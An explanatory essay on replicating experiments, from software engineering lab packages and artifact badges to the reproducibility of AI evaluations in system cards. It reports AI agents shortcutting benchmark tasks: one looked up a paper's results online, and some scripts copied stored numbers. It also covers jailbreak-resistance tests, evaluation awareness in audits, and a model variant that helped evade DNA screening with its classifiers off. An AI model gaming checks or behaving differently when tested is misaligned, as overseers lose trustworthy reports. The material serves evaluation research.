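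At the adaptation meeting for the Valencia replication, the two teams agreed to replace the 16 hours of lectures with a four-hour refresher, because the students had already learned the techniques. They also agreed to shorten the sessions from four hours to two and to drop code reading. The experimenters asked no questions while the replication was under way.

The Valencia students' tests caught about 70% of the defects with either technique, compared with about 82% in Madrid. The Madrid researchers wondered whether the training had been worse, but they had reason to doubt it because the package contained all their training material and a senior professor of testing had taught the students. At the combination meeting, they learned that the Valencia team had not used that material because it was designed for beginners, and had set a simpler exercise of its own instead.

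The meeting also revealed that the replication hardly affected the students' grades, whereas in Madrid the experiment determined whether students passed the course. The first session had started with 15 to 30 minutes of explanation, which left about 90 minutes for a task that needed two hours. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores. None was apparent from the data, and the package had already included the training material.

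In Seville, the experimenters had too few computers, so they put students in pairs. The Madrid team offered two options, which were to keep the same pairs throughout or never repeat a pair, but the experimenters mixed the two. They also created groups of unequal size, and a mistake in the random assignment gave some pairs the same program more than once. During the sessions they forgot to hand out a supplementary sheet and gave some students the program's specification too early. These two errors happened to cancel out, because the sheet was mainly for students without the specification.

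Juristo and colleagues attributed the design errors partly to an incomplete design in the package and partly to who attended the adaptation meeting. The person from Seville coordinated the course but did not run the replication or train the students, so some of the decisions made there may never have reached the people who needed them.

The Madrid researchers and the experimenters at Universidad ORT Uruguay could not meet beforehand, so they used email. The Uruguay team consulted Madrid only about changes it considered important and made others on its own. It used one of the experiment's own programs for training and had students apply both techniques in a single session. The Madrid researchers learned the full extent of the changes only at the combination meeting. They judged that the training change was unnecessary, that the single session perhaps was too, and that either could have had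 a large effect on the results.

Juristo and colleagues concluded that both meetings were essential. Their evidence is stronger for the combination meeting, which in all three cases uncovered facts that nobody had written down. The evidence for the adaptation meeting comes from comparing one site that didn't have it with two that did, and those two also had serious problems. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested their own proposal on a single experiment. The replicators also belonged to the same research network and were highly motivated, so strangers might have done worse.

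Their list of problems is in some ways encouraging for written packages, because apart from the shortage of time in Valencia and the unnecessary changes in Uruguay, they traced most of the trouble at least partly to defects in the package. All three teams wanted to know how to behave towards the participants, such as whether to answer questions about the programs or let students consult their notes, and one page of instructions would have settled this. The Seville team needed a better guide to preparing the handouts, and the team in Uruguay wanted electronic copies of the forms. The Valencia team could also have learned from a good package which parts of the training material to use with students who already knew the techniques.

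But it is hard to know in advance what a package is missing. After five runs in Madrid, nobody had written down how to treat participants, presumably because the people running the sessions already knew. This is a good argument for Mendonça's pilot studies, in which an outsider's confusion reveals what the package leaves out.

Offering to answer questions is not enough. Two of the three teams asked nothing during the replication, though both had problems that the Madrid researchers could have helped with. The Valencia team saw no reason to ask about training material it thought irrelevant, and the Uruguay team did not think its smaller changes were important enough to ask about. Juristo and colleagues therefore suggested a compulsory meeting just before the sessions to draw out any remaining doubts.

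A standard report could replace part of the combination meeting if every replicator used it to record how long each session lasted, what training the participants received and whether the study counted towards their grades. But it would reveal only the differences its designers had thought of. The report template in UPM 2011 lacked some fields for describing the design and context, so the replication team had to add them.

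Besides taking time, close contact makes replications less independent. Santos and colleagues expect replicators who work closely with one another to follow more similar procedures, which makes similar results more likely. That helps when the aim is to combine data, but Brooks and colleagues valued outside confirmation because it was independent. If the original team has been influencing its participants without realising it, a replicator who learns the procedure from that team may do the same.

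Juristo and colleagues report that most close replications of software engineering experiments by outsiders had produced different results from the original, and that only the original researchers had obtained similar results. The outsiders could have lacked tacit knowledge, or the original findings could have depended on something peculiar to one team or site. More contact between the two groups would probably bring their results closer together in either case, so agreement after close collaboration does not show which explanation is right. A successful replication from documents alone is stronger evidence for the original finding, although such replications are more likely to fail for uninteresting reasons.

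Researchers cannot use a lab package to warn others about a condition they have never thought to vary. Juristo and colleagues stress that a software engineering experiment involves many variables whose effects nobody understands. In Madrid the study had always counted towards students' grades, so there was little reason to suspect that this mattered until Valencia did things differently. A purely computational study has no students to motivate, but its results can still depend on some feature of the researchers' own computers that they have had no reason to notice.

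## Do self-contained packages run and give the published results?

In a test of 100 packages from software engineering papers, 40 ran fully, and only 14 of those gave the published results. Like AI evaluations, these packages are mostly software, and they have to work on computers their authors have never seen.

### A hundred packages from one conference

Muttakin and colleagues tested packages published at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 796 were still accessible and contained something to run. The researchers drew a random sample of 100, with each year represented in proportion to the number available. They tried to run each package in a clean software environment by following its instructions. If it had none, they spent up to two hours working out from the code how to run it. They generally allowed four hours for fixing errors.

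The work took about 650 person-hours, about 500 of them by the first author, who had over 12 years' experience as a developer. The second author then retried the 37 packages that the first could not run, and got one partly working by spotting a missing parameter. Two experienced people failed separately on the other 36, so the problem probably lies in those packages.

Forty packages ran fully, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run. Of the 40 that ran fully, 14 gave results that matched the paper, and 12 gave results that were partly or entirely different. Two produced no output, and the researchers could not check the output of the other 12 because the packages did not explain how to interpret it or what to compare it with.

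Newer packages were not reliably better. Eight of the 11 packages from 2021 ran fully, but only 10 of the 20 from 2023 and seven of the 22 from 2024 did. The samples are small, but one would expect the newest packages to do best, since the software they depend on has had the least time to change.

Only 13 of the 40 successes ran without changes. The most common repairs were to the computing environment, such as installing missing libraries or finding versions that worked together. The researchers spent five hours on one package's "division by zero" error before discovering that the authors' command lacked an option giving the program access to the graphics processor. Another package listed more than 100 required libraries, some of which pointed to folders on the author's computer.

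Muttakin and colleagues call this second problem "configuration leakage". It is a computational version of tacit knowledge, but easier to detect than an experimenter's unwritten habits, because authors can try their package on a clean machine before releasing it. That takes much less work than a pilot study with a new class of students.

Some of the 26 packages that ran without confirming their papers may have given different results because of the hardware or settings used, rather than because the papers were wrong. Some packages in the sample needed 250 gigabytes of memory or several high-end graphics processors, so the researchers used the closest hardware they had and adjusted settings where the package allowed it. The average package in the field may well be worse than those in the sample, which came from ICSE, a prestigious conference, and excluded packages with dead links or no code.

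Packages that depend on a commercial AI model have done no better. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers about language models from ICSE and a sister conference in 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI's models and came with packages that looked usable, but only five packages were complete enough to run. None of the five fully reproduced its paper's results, although two seemed to do so in part. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because models vary in their answers and providers update them, but that does not explain why the other 13 packages were too incomplete to run.

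### What the working packages had in common

Muttakin and colleagues identified five components of good documentation:

- **Project metadata:** what the package is for and what it contains.
- **System specifications:** the operating system, hardware and external tools it needs, with version numbers.
- **Installation and environment setup:** the programming language and libraries, again with versions, and how to install them.
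- **Execution steps:** where to start, which commands to type and what output to expect.
- **Validation steps:** how to compare the output with particular tables or figures in the paper.

None of the packages that lacked all five ran. Among those with two components, 37.5% ran and 55.6% reproduced the published results. With all five, the figures were 85.7% and 83.3%. (The second figure in each pair is presumably a share of the packages that ran, since it could not otherwise be higher than the first.)

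These differences are large, but the paper does not give the number of packages in each group. The group with all five components must have been small, because only 6.3% of packages had adequate validation steps. If, for example, it had seven packages and six ran, one more failure would have lowered the success rate from 85.7% to 71.4%.

Good documentation may not be the reason some packages ran well. Researchers who write careful instructions probably test their code carefully too, so their packages might have run well even with worse instructions. Simple programs are easier both to document and to run. The people who judged the documentation had also struggled with the packages, and a missing version number is much more noticeable after a failed installation than after a successful one.

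The individual repairs are better evidence that documentation matters. When a program fails without a certain option and works with it, the missing option was clearly at least part of the problem. Other users' complaints also suggest that documentation matters. In the survey for *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research*, 130 researchers described difficulties with other people's packages. The most common was a lack of clear instructions for use, encountered by 103 of them. Sixty had needed to change the source code, and 28 had rewritten the software themselves. These figures count the researchers who have ever had each problem, so they do not measure what share of packages is faulty.

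Validation steps look like the easiest improvement. Researchers already have the correct output when they publish a paper, so they only need to save a copy and say which table it belongs to. That might have let Muttakin and colleagues check the 12 packages that ran fully but whose results they could not verify.

### Containers

A container bundles a program with the libraries and system files it needs, so the program behaves in much the same way on different computers. It is the most direct way to make a computational package self-contained. Muttakin and colleagues used containers to run old packages, including one from 2015 that needed a 2012 version of the Ubuntu operating system.

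About 67% of the packages with containers or similar environments ran, compared with 31% of those with only source code. The packages with these environments also reproduced the published results more often (52% against 33%). The paper does not clearly state the counts behind these percentages. Careful authors may also be more likely to provide a container, which could explain some of the difference.

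When a container fails, it can be harder to repair than ordinary code. The researchers could not repair 57% of the containerised packages that failed, because they could not get inside the container or could not work out how it was configured. They therefore recommend supplying the source code as well, so that a replicator can get started with the container and read the code to find out what the program does. Anyone who wants to change the study also needs to know what the program does.

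Containers do not stop a package from ageing. One researcher in the survey warned that software which compiles today may not compile in five years, and that "having containers does not always solve this problem". For example, if building a container requires downloading a library, the build will fail once that library disappears. Another respondent pointed out that it is hard to judge a program's speed inside a virtual machine, a heavier kind of bundle that simulates a whole computer.

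### Repair notes for other people's packages

Muttakin and colleagues also published a record of their attempt to run each of the 100 packages. It includes a summary, a log of the run, a description of any changes to the code, updated instructions and any error messages. They did not change the original packages.

Publishing separate notes on a replication is a practical answer to an old complaint about lab packages, that they contained no record of earlier replications. An outsider can do this without waiting for the original authors to update anything, but someone who downloads the original package will not know the notes exist unless there is a link to them.

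Four evaluators from outside the team checked the records for 20 packages. They tried each package twice, first with its original instructions and then with the new ones. They rated 18 of the 20 records as accurate without changes, and found the new instructions better in 12 cases. Eleven of the 12 code changes they tested worked. The evaluators disagreed about only one package, because one evaluator's computer already had programming tools that a clean machine would lack.

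This comparison comes close to an experiment on whether better documentation helps, since the packages were the same each time. But the evaluators always used the original instructions first, so they had some practice by the second attempt. The results are also mainly ratings, and a count of how many packages ran with each set of instructions would have been more informative.

### What a badge guarantees

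Conferences have tried to improve packages by reviewing them and awarding badges. Winter, Timperley and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations*, trace the practice in software engineering to a conference in 2011. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) later introduced five badges:

| Badge | What it requires | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The files are in a long-term archive | The files may not run, since nobody has to try them |
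| Functional | Reviewers find the files documented, relevant, reasonably complete and able to run | The output may differ from the paper |
| Reusable | The files meet a higher standard, so that others can build on them | The output may differ from the paper |
| Results reproduced | Another team gets the main results with the authors' files | The files may stop working, or may contain a mistake that the other team repeated |
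| Results replicated | Another team gets the main results without the authors' files | The authors' own package may not work |

A package can be "complete" under the ACM's rules without containing proprietary parts, as long as it explains how to get them. An AI evaluation could therefore earn a Functional badge even if it depends on a commercial model that its owner might withdraw the following year.

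The ACM also lets each conference interpret the criteria, and reviewers do not always interpret them the same way. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drafted a more detailed scoring guide, and two of them separately applied it to 24 packages. They agreed on the final badge for only 54.2% of the packages. They disagreed, for example, about whether a Functional package had to reproduce the whole study or just complete a representative run. After they clarified the rules, their agreement on 60 other packages was strong. Ordinary reviewers might agree less often, because these two had written the guide and had plenty of practice with it, but much of the inconsistency seems to have come from vague criteria.

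Even the demanding "results reproduced" badge does not mean that a package is easy to use later. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested 97 packages from two computer security conferences, all of which had this badge. They did not contact the authors, and generally stopped after an hour. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, gives the full counts:

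| Stage | Packages remaining |
|---|---|
| Had a results-reproduced badge | 97 |
| Could be found, with all essential parts | 85 |
| Needed no unusual hardware or software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Took less than 10 minutes of active work | 23 |

Three packages that had worked during the study were unusable four months later. A badge is best understood as certifying that the package worked for the reviewers when they tested it.

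Badges may still be useful, since the study had no comparison group of packages without them, and a respectable 43 of the 62 packages suited to ordinary equipment ran within an hour. Mirkovic and colleagues did not check whether the output was correct. Their main complaint was that authors used many different packaging tools, with 38% of the packages using more than one, so they called for a common standard. Mirkovic and Balenson have separately proposed "living artifacts", in which the published version stays fixed while other people maintain newer versions that link back to it. In 1999, Basili and colleagues had hoped for something similar from lab packages.

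A badge is also weak evidence that the package agrees with the paper. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) studied 23 software engineering papers whose packages all had the Reusable badge, and found 20 tables, in 13 of the papers, where the published numbers differed from the package's output. In nine of these tables, the public code or data was not the version used for the paper. Five mismatches were copying errors, four were rounding errors, and two came from mistakes in the package. Many were trivial, such as 66.3 instead of 66.4, but one table had a value of about 10 to the power of 285,960 where the package gave about 10 to the power of 506.

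The original authors confirmed 14 of the 16 mismatches that Baek and Pradel reported to them. So when a replicator gets a different number, the error may well be in the paper. This is much easier to check when the package includes the saved output behind each table.

Many packages never go through review. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* counted 196 papers with packages at one leading conference between 2015 and 2018. Authors submitted packages for evaluation for only 74 of these papers, and reviewers accepted 64. Survey respondents complained that preparing a package for review took a lot of time and did little for their careers.

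### Can AI agents repair the packages?

Much of the trouble so far has come from tasks that AI agents now do well, such as installing libraries and tracing errors. If an agent can get a messy package running in a few minutes, it may not be worth asking every researcher to follow a standard structure.

CORE-Bench is the usual test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results. Agents have to run the code from a paper and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench* (2024) had 270 tasks based on 90 papers and reported that its own agent scored 60% on the easiest level. At the hardest level, agents get the code, the data and the README (the introductory text file), but no container or separate instructions for running the code.

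Agents can now do almost all the tasks at that level. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a corrected version with 39 tasks. The best agent scored 100%, and the next four scored 97.4%. The leading agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from fields the original benchmark did not cover, such as physics and engineering.

The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 51.3% with the benchmark authors' scaffold. GPT-5 had scored 26.7% in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), with the benchmark authors' scaffold on the uncorrected tasks, but scored 84.6% with Codex on the corrected tasks. Evidently, some of the apparent progress since 2025 came from better scaffolds and corrected tasks rather than better models.

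Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised study with people. Five researchers attempted to reproduce results from 20 papers, making 25 attempts with an agent and 25 without. The attempts without an agent took 2.11 times as long on average, and five of them hit the three-hour limit, which no attempt with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The participants were all among the paper's authors and knew when they had an agent to help, but enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

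These results weaken the case for standardising the format of packages. An agent can search every folder of an unfamiliar package in seconds and can work out many missing version numbers by trial and error.

However, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench favours projects that are already reproducible, because its tasks come from Code Ocean, a site that stores research code with a working environment. High scores show that agents can rebuild an environment when all the necessary parts exist. Nadgir and colleagues' study with people did include papers that nobody had verified, so it had no correct answers to check against. It measured speed and could not show how often the results were right.

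Agents also need monitoring, because they sometimes find the answer without doing the work. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in the old version of the benchmark that allowed this, for instance because the result was already in a saved file. In another case, an agent that could not find its data looked up the paper's results online and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition.

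Baek and Pradel built an agent called Artisan that writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper, so that a person can read the script and run it again without the agent. A second model checks whether the script computes the results or just copies stored numbers. With GPT-5.1, Artisan succeeded on 44 of 60 tables, and newer models would probably do better. Two of its scripts copied the results, compared with 21 when the researchers removed the check.

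Artisan's successes also show that good documentation helps agents. Three agents all reproduced the same six tables, and the README gave clear instructions for five of them. Harder cases needed more guidance. For one table, the paper reported p-values (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) adjusted for running many tests, but the public code saved the unadjusted ones. Artisan corrected this after learning that its numbers did not match. The correction was right, but an agent that keeps changing an analysis until it gets the published answer could also hide a genuine error.

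Getting a program to run is no longer the main difficulty for agents that review packages. Wu and colleagues found that most of the remaining disagreements between agents and human reviewers were about whether the output supported a claim in the paper or whether a new use of the package counted as real reuse. Authors can make the first judgement much easier by stating which output supports which claim. Wu and colleagues also ask reviewers, in their guide, to record every change they make, from installing a library to altering the experiment. A package does not qualify as Functional if the experiment had to be altered. Agents that repair AI evaluations could keep a similar record.

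Some packages cannot be repaired because the information needed is gone. Baek and Pradel had to drop nine papers while building their benchmark because they could not reproduce any table within eight hours, for reasons that included missing datasets, raw data and scripts. They also excluded seven papers that relied on OpenAI's models, and these papers are the most like AI evaluations. They acknowledged that Artisan could not reproduce its own results, because it requires an exact match and its language model does not always give the same output.

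An agent cannot recover a prompt that nobody saved, or find out which of two plausible settings the original team chose. It can pick a setting, and the package will then run and produce a believable score, but that score may be for a different test from the one in the paper.

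## What do AI developers and evaluators release, and do the same gaps appear?

AI developers publish a lot about their evaluations, but they write mainly for people who want to understand the results, and anyone trying to repeat a test will often find something missing. The main document is the system card, a report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, has more than 200 pages. Which parts are missing depends largely on whether the test is a public benchmark or one the developer built for itself.

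### Public benchmarks in system cards

Evaluations on public benchmarks are easier to replicate because anyone can get the test items. One such benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Anthropic lists it under "agentic search" and includes the test's blocklist as an appendix to the Fable 5.1 card. The list presumably covers websites where a model with a search tool might find the answers. Without the list, a replicator could get a higher score simply because the model looked up answers. Lab packages tended to omit this kind of procedural detail.

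System cards also describe test settings. According to the technology firm Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's default for the earlier Claude Fable 5 was to run each test five times and average the scores, with the model's reasoning effort at its maximum and the usual randomness in its word choice. The firm also notes that in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, a safety refusal interrupted the work and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. The score therefore reflects both models, and repeating the test properly requires both of them and the rule for switching.

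Published settings are sometimes wrong. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on a test called Vending-Bench, from "max" to "high". It also changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. OpenAI reports a more serious mistake in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It had misconfigured its HealthBench evaluations, which concern medical questions, and it revised the scores 19 days after publication.

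Both companies deserve some credit for keeping change logs, which the lab package in the Madrid trial lacked. But a reader with only the first version of either card would have had little chance of noticing these errors. A log written during the run would at least show which settings the harness used.

Access to the right model can be a bigger obstacle than the settings. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that its cybersecurity results for Astra come from a configuration called Daybreak Blue, not the default one. An ordinary customer could therefore run every item in the benchmark and still not be testing the same configuration.

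Anthropic's models raise the same difficulty. The company explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that apply successfully can use Mythos. In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic notes throughout which of the two it tested. Readers therefore know what each score applies to, but those without access to Mythos can't check its scores.

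### Tests that developers build for themselves

In-house tests are harder to repeat. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, for example, consist of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use of its products. The score is the share of cases in which the model's responses and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI reports two facts that readers need to interpret the scores. It built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use, and it runs the test without the extra safeguards that surround the model in its products.

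OpenAI also warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets, among other things, change over time. To allow some comparison, it lists older models' scores alongside the new model's, but these come from the latest versions of the older models, which may differ from the versions it launched. Two successive cards can therefore give different scores for what looks like the same model on the same benchmark, and a reader can't tell how much of the difference is due to changes in the model rather than the test. Solari and colleagues had a similar problem with the changing materials of their defect-detection experiments.

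Some of OpenAI's descriptions are precise. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), an attacker program can make several attempts over a long conversation, and OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. The score therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model resisted 99% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would resist all of them about 90% of the time with ten attempts but only about 37% of the time with a hundred. A reader who knows the rule and the number of attempts can interpret the result, but a replicator would also need the attackers, which OpenAI derived from its own internal exercises.

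Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is another example. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the audit's scoring rules from the Mythos 5.2 system card. One rule measures evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An investigator examines each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

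This explains a marking rule better than many lab packages did, but cheema still found it surprisingly hard to tell how common evaluation awareness had been, because of confusing wording and incomplete results. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that spots a test might behave better than usual, or might mention its suspicion and otherwise behave much the same. cheema is only one critic, but per-item results would largely settle the complaint, since an outsider could read the transcripts that scored 6 or more and see what the model had done. Repeating the audit would still require access to the model's internal activity, which customers of an online service don't have.

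OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes some exploratory biology tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of Bio-Probe, which measures how well a model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet made them public.

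This test depends on keeping the results secret, because a model already exposed to them would be recalling them rather than predicting them. Once the academics publish, an outsider could build much the same test, but by then newer models may have been exposed to the answers. Anyone checking GPT-6.2's score would need the 21 results now, and would also want the model's individual estimates, because a couple of lucky guesses could noticeably change an average over so few experiments.

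OpenAI built an internal version of ExploitBench because the public items might have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data. The internal version uses 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Since these flaws are public, another team could assemble a similar set and see whether it gets a similar result. This would be a looser replication than running the same 20 items, but it might be more informative because it would show whether the result depends on OpenAI's selection.

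### An independent evaluator's report

Outside evaluators have more reason than developers to explain their methods, because readers need grounds for trusting them. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, published a summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and a full technical report. The full report includes all its benchmark results, its methods and their limitations, and a review of the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it.

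One of its tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio explains that these scores are "refusal-corrected", meaning that they leave out questions the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, its refusal-corrected score is 60%, but it has correctly answered only 36% of all the questions. The refusal-corrected score is the better measure of what the model knows, while the lower figure is closer to what a user would get from it. Someone who repeated the test without knowing the rule might easily think that one of the two teams had made a mistake.

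SecureBio's most important finding came from a different test, in which the model gets requests for help evading the safety checks on synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI uses separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous requests about biology, and it gave SecureBio an early variant of the model with these turned off. This variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%. Every variant with the full safeguards refused all the requests.

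The evaluation led to an improvement in the model, but outsiders can't replicate its main result. OpenAI never offered the early variant for sale and has since replaced it. Even with a complete package from SecureBio, including every prompt and script, an outsider could test only a different configuration. SecureBio could in principle preserve the saved output so that somebody else could read the responses and check the 2.1%. Because the material is so hazardous, such a reproduction would probably require restricted access.

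The table compares what these organisations have published about seven of the tests with the main difficulty in repeating each one.

| Test and model | Test items | Scoring | Main obstacle for a replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 | Public, with Anthropic's blocklist | Answers compared with known ones | The model exists only on Anthropic's terms |
| ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra | Public | Whether the attack works | The result comes from restricted access |
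| Internal version of ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra | 20 recent flaws, described by type and date | Whether the attack works | Finding out which 20 flaws OpenAI used |
| Production Benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra | Described as difficult cases from real use | Share of responses within OpenAI's policies | The conversations and graders are OpenAI's own, and they change |
| Behavioural audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts | Scale of 1 to 10, with a threshold of 6 | The scoring needs access to the model's internal activity |
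| Bio-Probe, GPT-6.2 Astra | 21 unpublished results | Probability estimates compared with outcomes | The results are private |
| Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra | Expert questions | Accuracy on the questions the model answered | The variant without classifiers is not on sale |

The organisations explain, at least in outline, how they score most of these tests, but few outsiders could assemble all the other parts. The outputs behind a score are not commonly available either. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes standardised results for individual test items as rare in evaluation reporting generally, and adds that researchers often omit settings or scatter them across papers, log files and code repositories.

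### One benchmark, two scores

This disorder can give the same model very different scores. Batzner and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, had two published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. The scores were 63.7 and 48.8, and they differed because they came from different harnesses. The gap of 14.9 points is equivalent to about 2,100 questions. It was too large to be chance, since random variation on a test of this length is usually less than one point.

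Software can make a large difference even in a multiple-choice test, because the harness has to turn each question into a prompt and then determine which answer the model has chosen, and there are several reasonable ways to do both. One harness might select whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability of coming next, according to the model. Another might compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full wording of each answer. A model could easily do well by the first method and badly by the second, for example if the correct answer has unusual wording.

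Neither score was a mistake, and Batzner and colleagues keep both as valid records. But comparing either one with a score from elsewhere can mislead. A model that scored 55 would be 8.7 points behind LLaMA 65B or 6.2 points ahead of it, depending on which LLaMA score the reader used.

Untidy lab packages mostly waste the replicator's time. Gaps in AI releases are more likely to lead to a false conclusion that nobody notices, because people routinely put AI scores from different sources in a single table. Developers do this too. Anthropic notes that the figures for other companies' models in its Fable 5.1 card generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. This is understandable, since rerunning every test on every rival would be expensive, and Anthropic is open about it. But in such a comparison, a difference between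 harnesses could pass for a difference between models. The LLaMA discrepancy was large enough to make people investigate, but a three-point discrepancy probably wouldn't have been.

Sometimes even the name of the benchmark is ambiguous. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, give the example of a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They traced the number to the accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500, as published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A lower score on the whole of MATH would not contradict that result. To prevent such confusion, Reuel and colleagues record each score with up to five levels of detail: the benchmark family, any composite index that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the section, and the metric.

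### What the audits found

System cards from two companies can't show how common these problems are. BetterBench, a 2024 assessment of AI benchmarks, pointed out missing replication scripts and statistics. In 2025, Angermeir and colleagues found that most of the research packages that relied on OpenAI's models were too incomplete to run. Reuel and colleagues have since done a much larger audit, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

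| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them | 96.5% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Reproducibility fields filled in by developers, where an outside party also reported a result | 0.0% |
| Reproducibility fields filled in by the outside party in those cases | 16.6% |
| Combinations of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
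| Scores from several organisations that differ by more than the study's 5% threshold | 51.9% |

The first figure comes from a strict test, in which a report that omits even one required setting counts as incomplete. The settings that Reuel and colleagues look for include two that control randomness, the maximum answer length, the prompt template, and how the model reasons. The test is fair for replicators, because one unknown setting can be enough to change a score, but the figure doesn't mean that 96.5% of results come with no information.

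The audit behind the 0.0% figure for developers measures whether settings have reached a database that draws on leaderboards, papers and the logs of common harnesses. Anthropic does describe its settings in system cards, so the figure can't mean that developers never disclose them, but a setting on page 253 of a PDF may well be missing from the database. Outside evaluators often use harnesses that log settings automatically, which probably explains part of their lead, and even they filled in only about a sixth of the fields. The safest reading is that settings are seldom passed on with the scores, so someone comparing models on a leaderboard usually won't see them, even if the developer has published them.

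The last figure in the table also comes from a small and probably atypical sample, since only 1.8% of the combinations of model and benchmark have results from more than one party. People may be more likely to retest a famous model or a score they find suspicious. Still, where a second result exists, it differs noticeably from the first about half the time. The LLaMA case was unusual for its size and fame, but disagreement itself seems fairly common.

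### Checklists for readers and packages for replicators

The most common response to poor reporting has been to write a checklist. Two recent examples, Eval Factsheets and STREAM, set out what people should disclose when they publish an evaluation, but neither provides a format for the data from a run. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice from 2020 to 2025 and extracted 730 separate recommendations. They also compared their own system with 15 earlier efforts, and classed Eval Factsheets and STREAM as partial guides to what a report should contain.

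That is a reasonable division of labour, because a checklist and a package serve different people. Someone reading a report wants to know how far to trust a score and what they can compare it with. For this, it may be enough to know that a judging model marked the answers from 1 to 10 and that the evaluators counted scores of 6 or more. A replicator needs the judge's instructions, the exact version of the judging model, and the transcripts it marked. An evaluator could truthfully complete every item on a checklist and still leave the replicator with nothing to run. A folder with all the code and data, meanwhile, might run perfectly without helping a policy official understand whether the test measured anything important.

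Checklists have the clear advantage of working for tests that nobody can release. SecureBio can review its assessment against AEF-1 without giving anyone the means to evade DNA screening. For the more dangerous tests, most readers may never get anything better than a good checklist.

Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of checklists that people fill in by hand, arguing that they take a lot of effort, repeat work already done for system cards, and have not been widely adopted. Software engineers seem not to have widely adopted Conradi's 2001 document standard either. Reuel and colleagues therefore fill in their own cards automatically from existing sources as far as possible, and allow blanks. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to learn which missing items would stop their work and which would just be nice to have. Apa and colleagues had asked for a similar distinction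 in Solari's template.

Automatic extraction should reduce the burden, but it can find only what somebody has published. Reuel and colleagues accept this limit and leave out decisions that usually have no published trace, such as pilot runs, commitments made before the test, and fixes made halfway through it. They suggest recording these elsewhere, for instance by registering the plan in advance. That is probably wise if the aim is to get people to use the system, but much of the tacit knowledge lies in these decisions. The Madrid researchers, for example, learned some things only by meeting the Valencia team, and no program could have extracted those from documents.

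### How each gap compares

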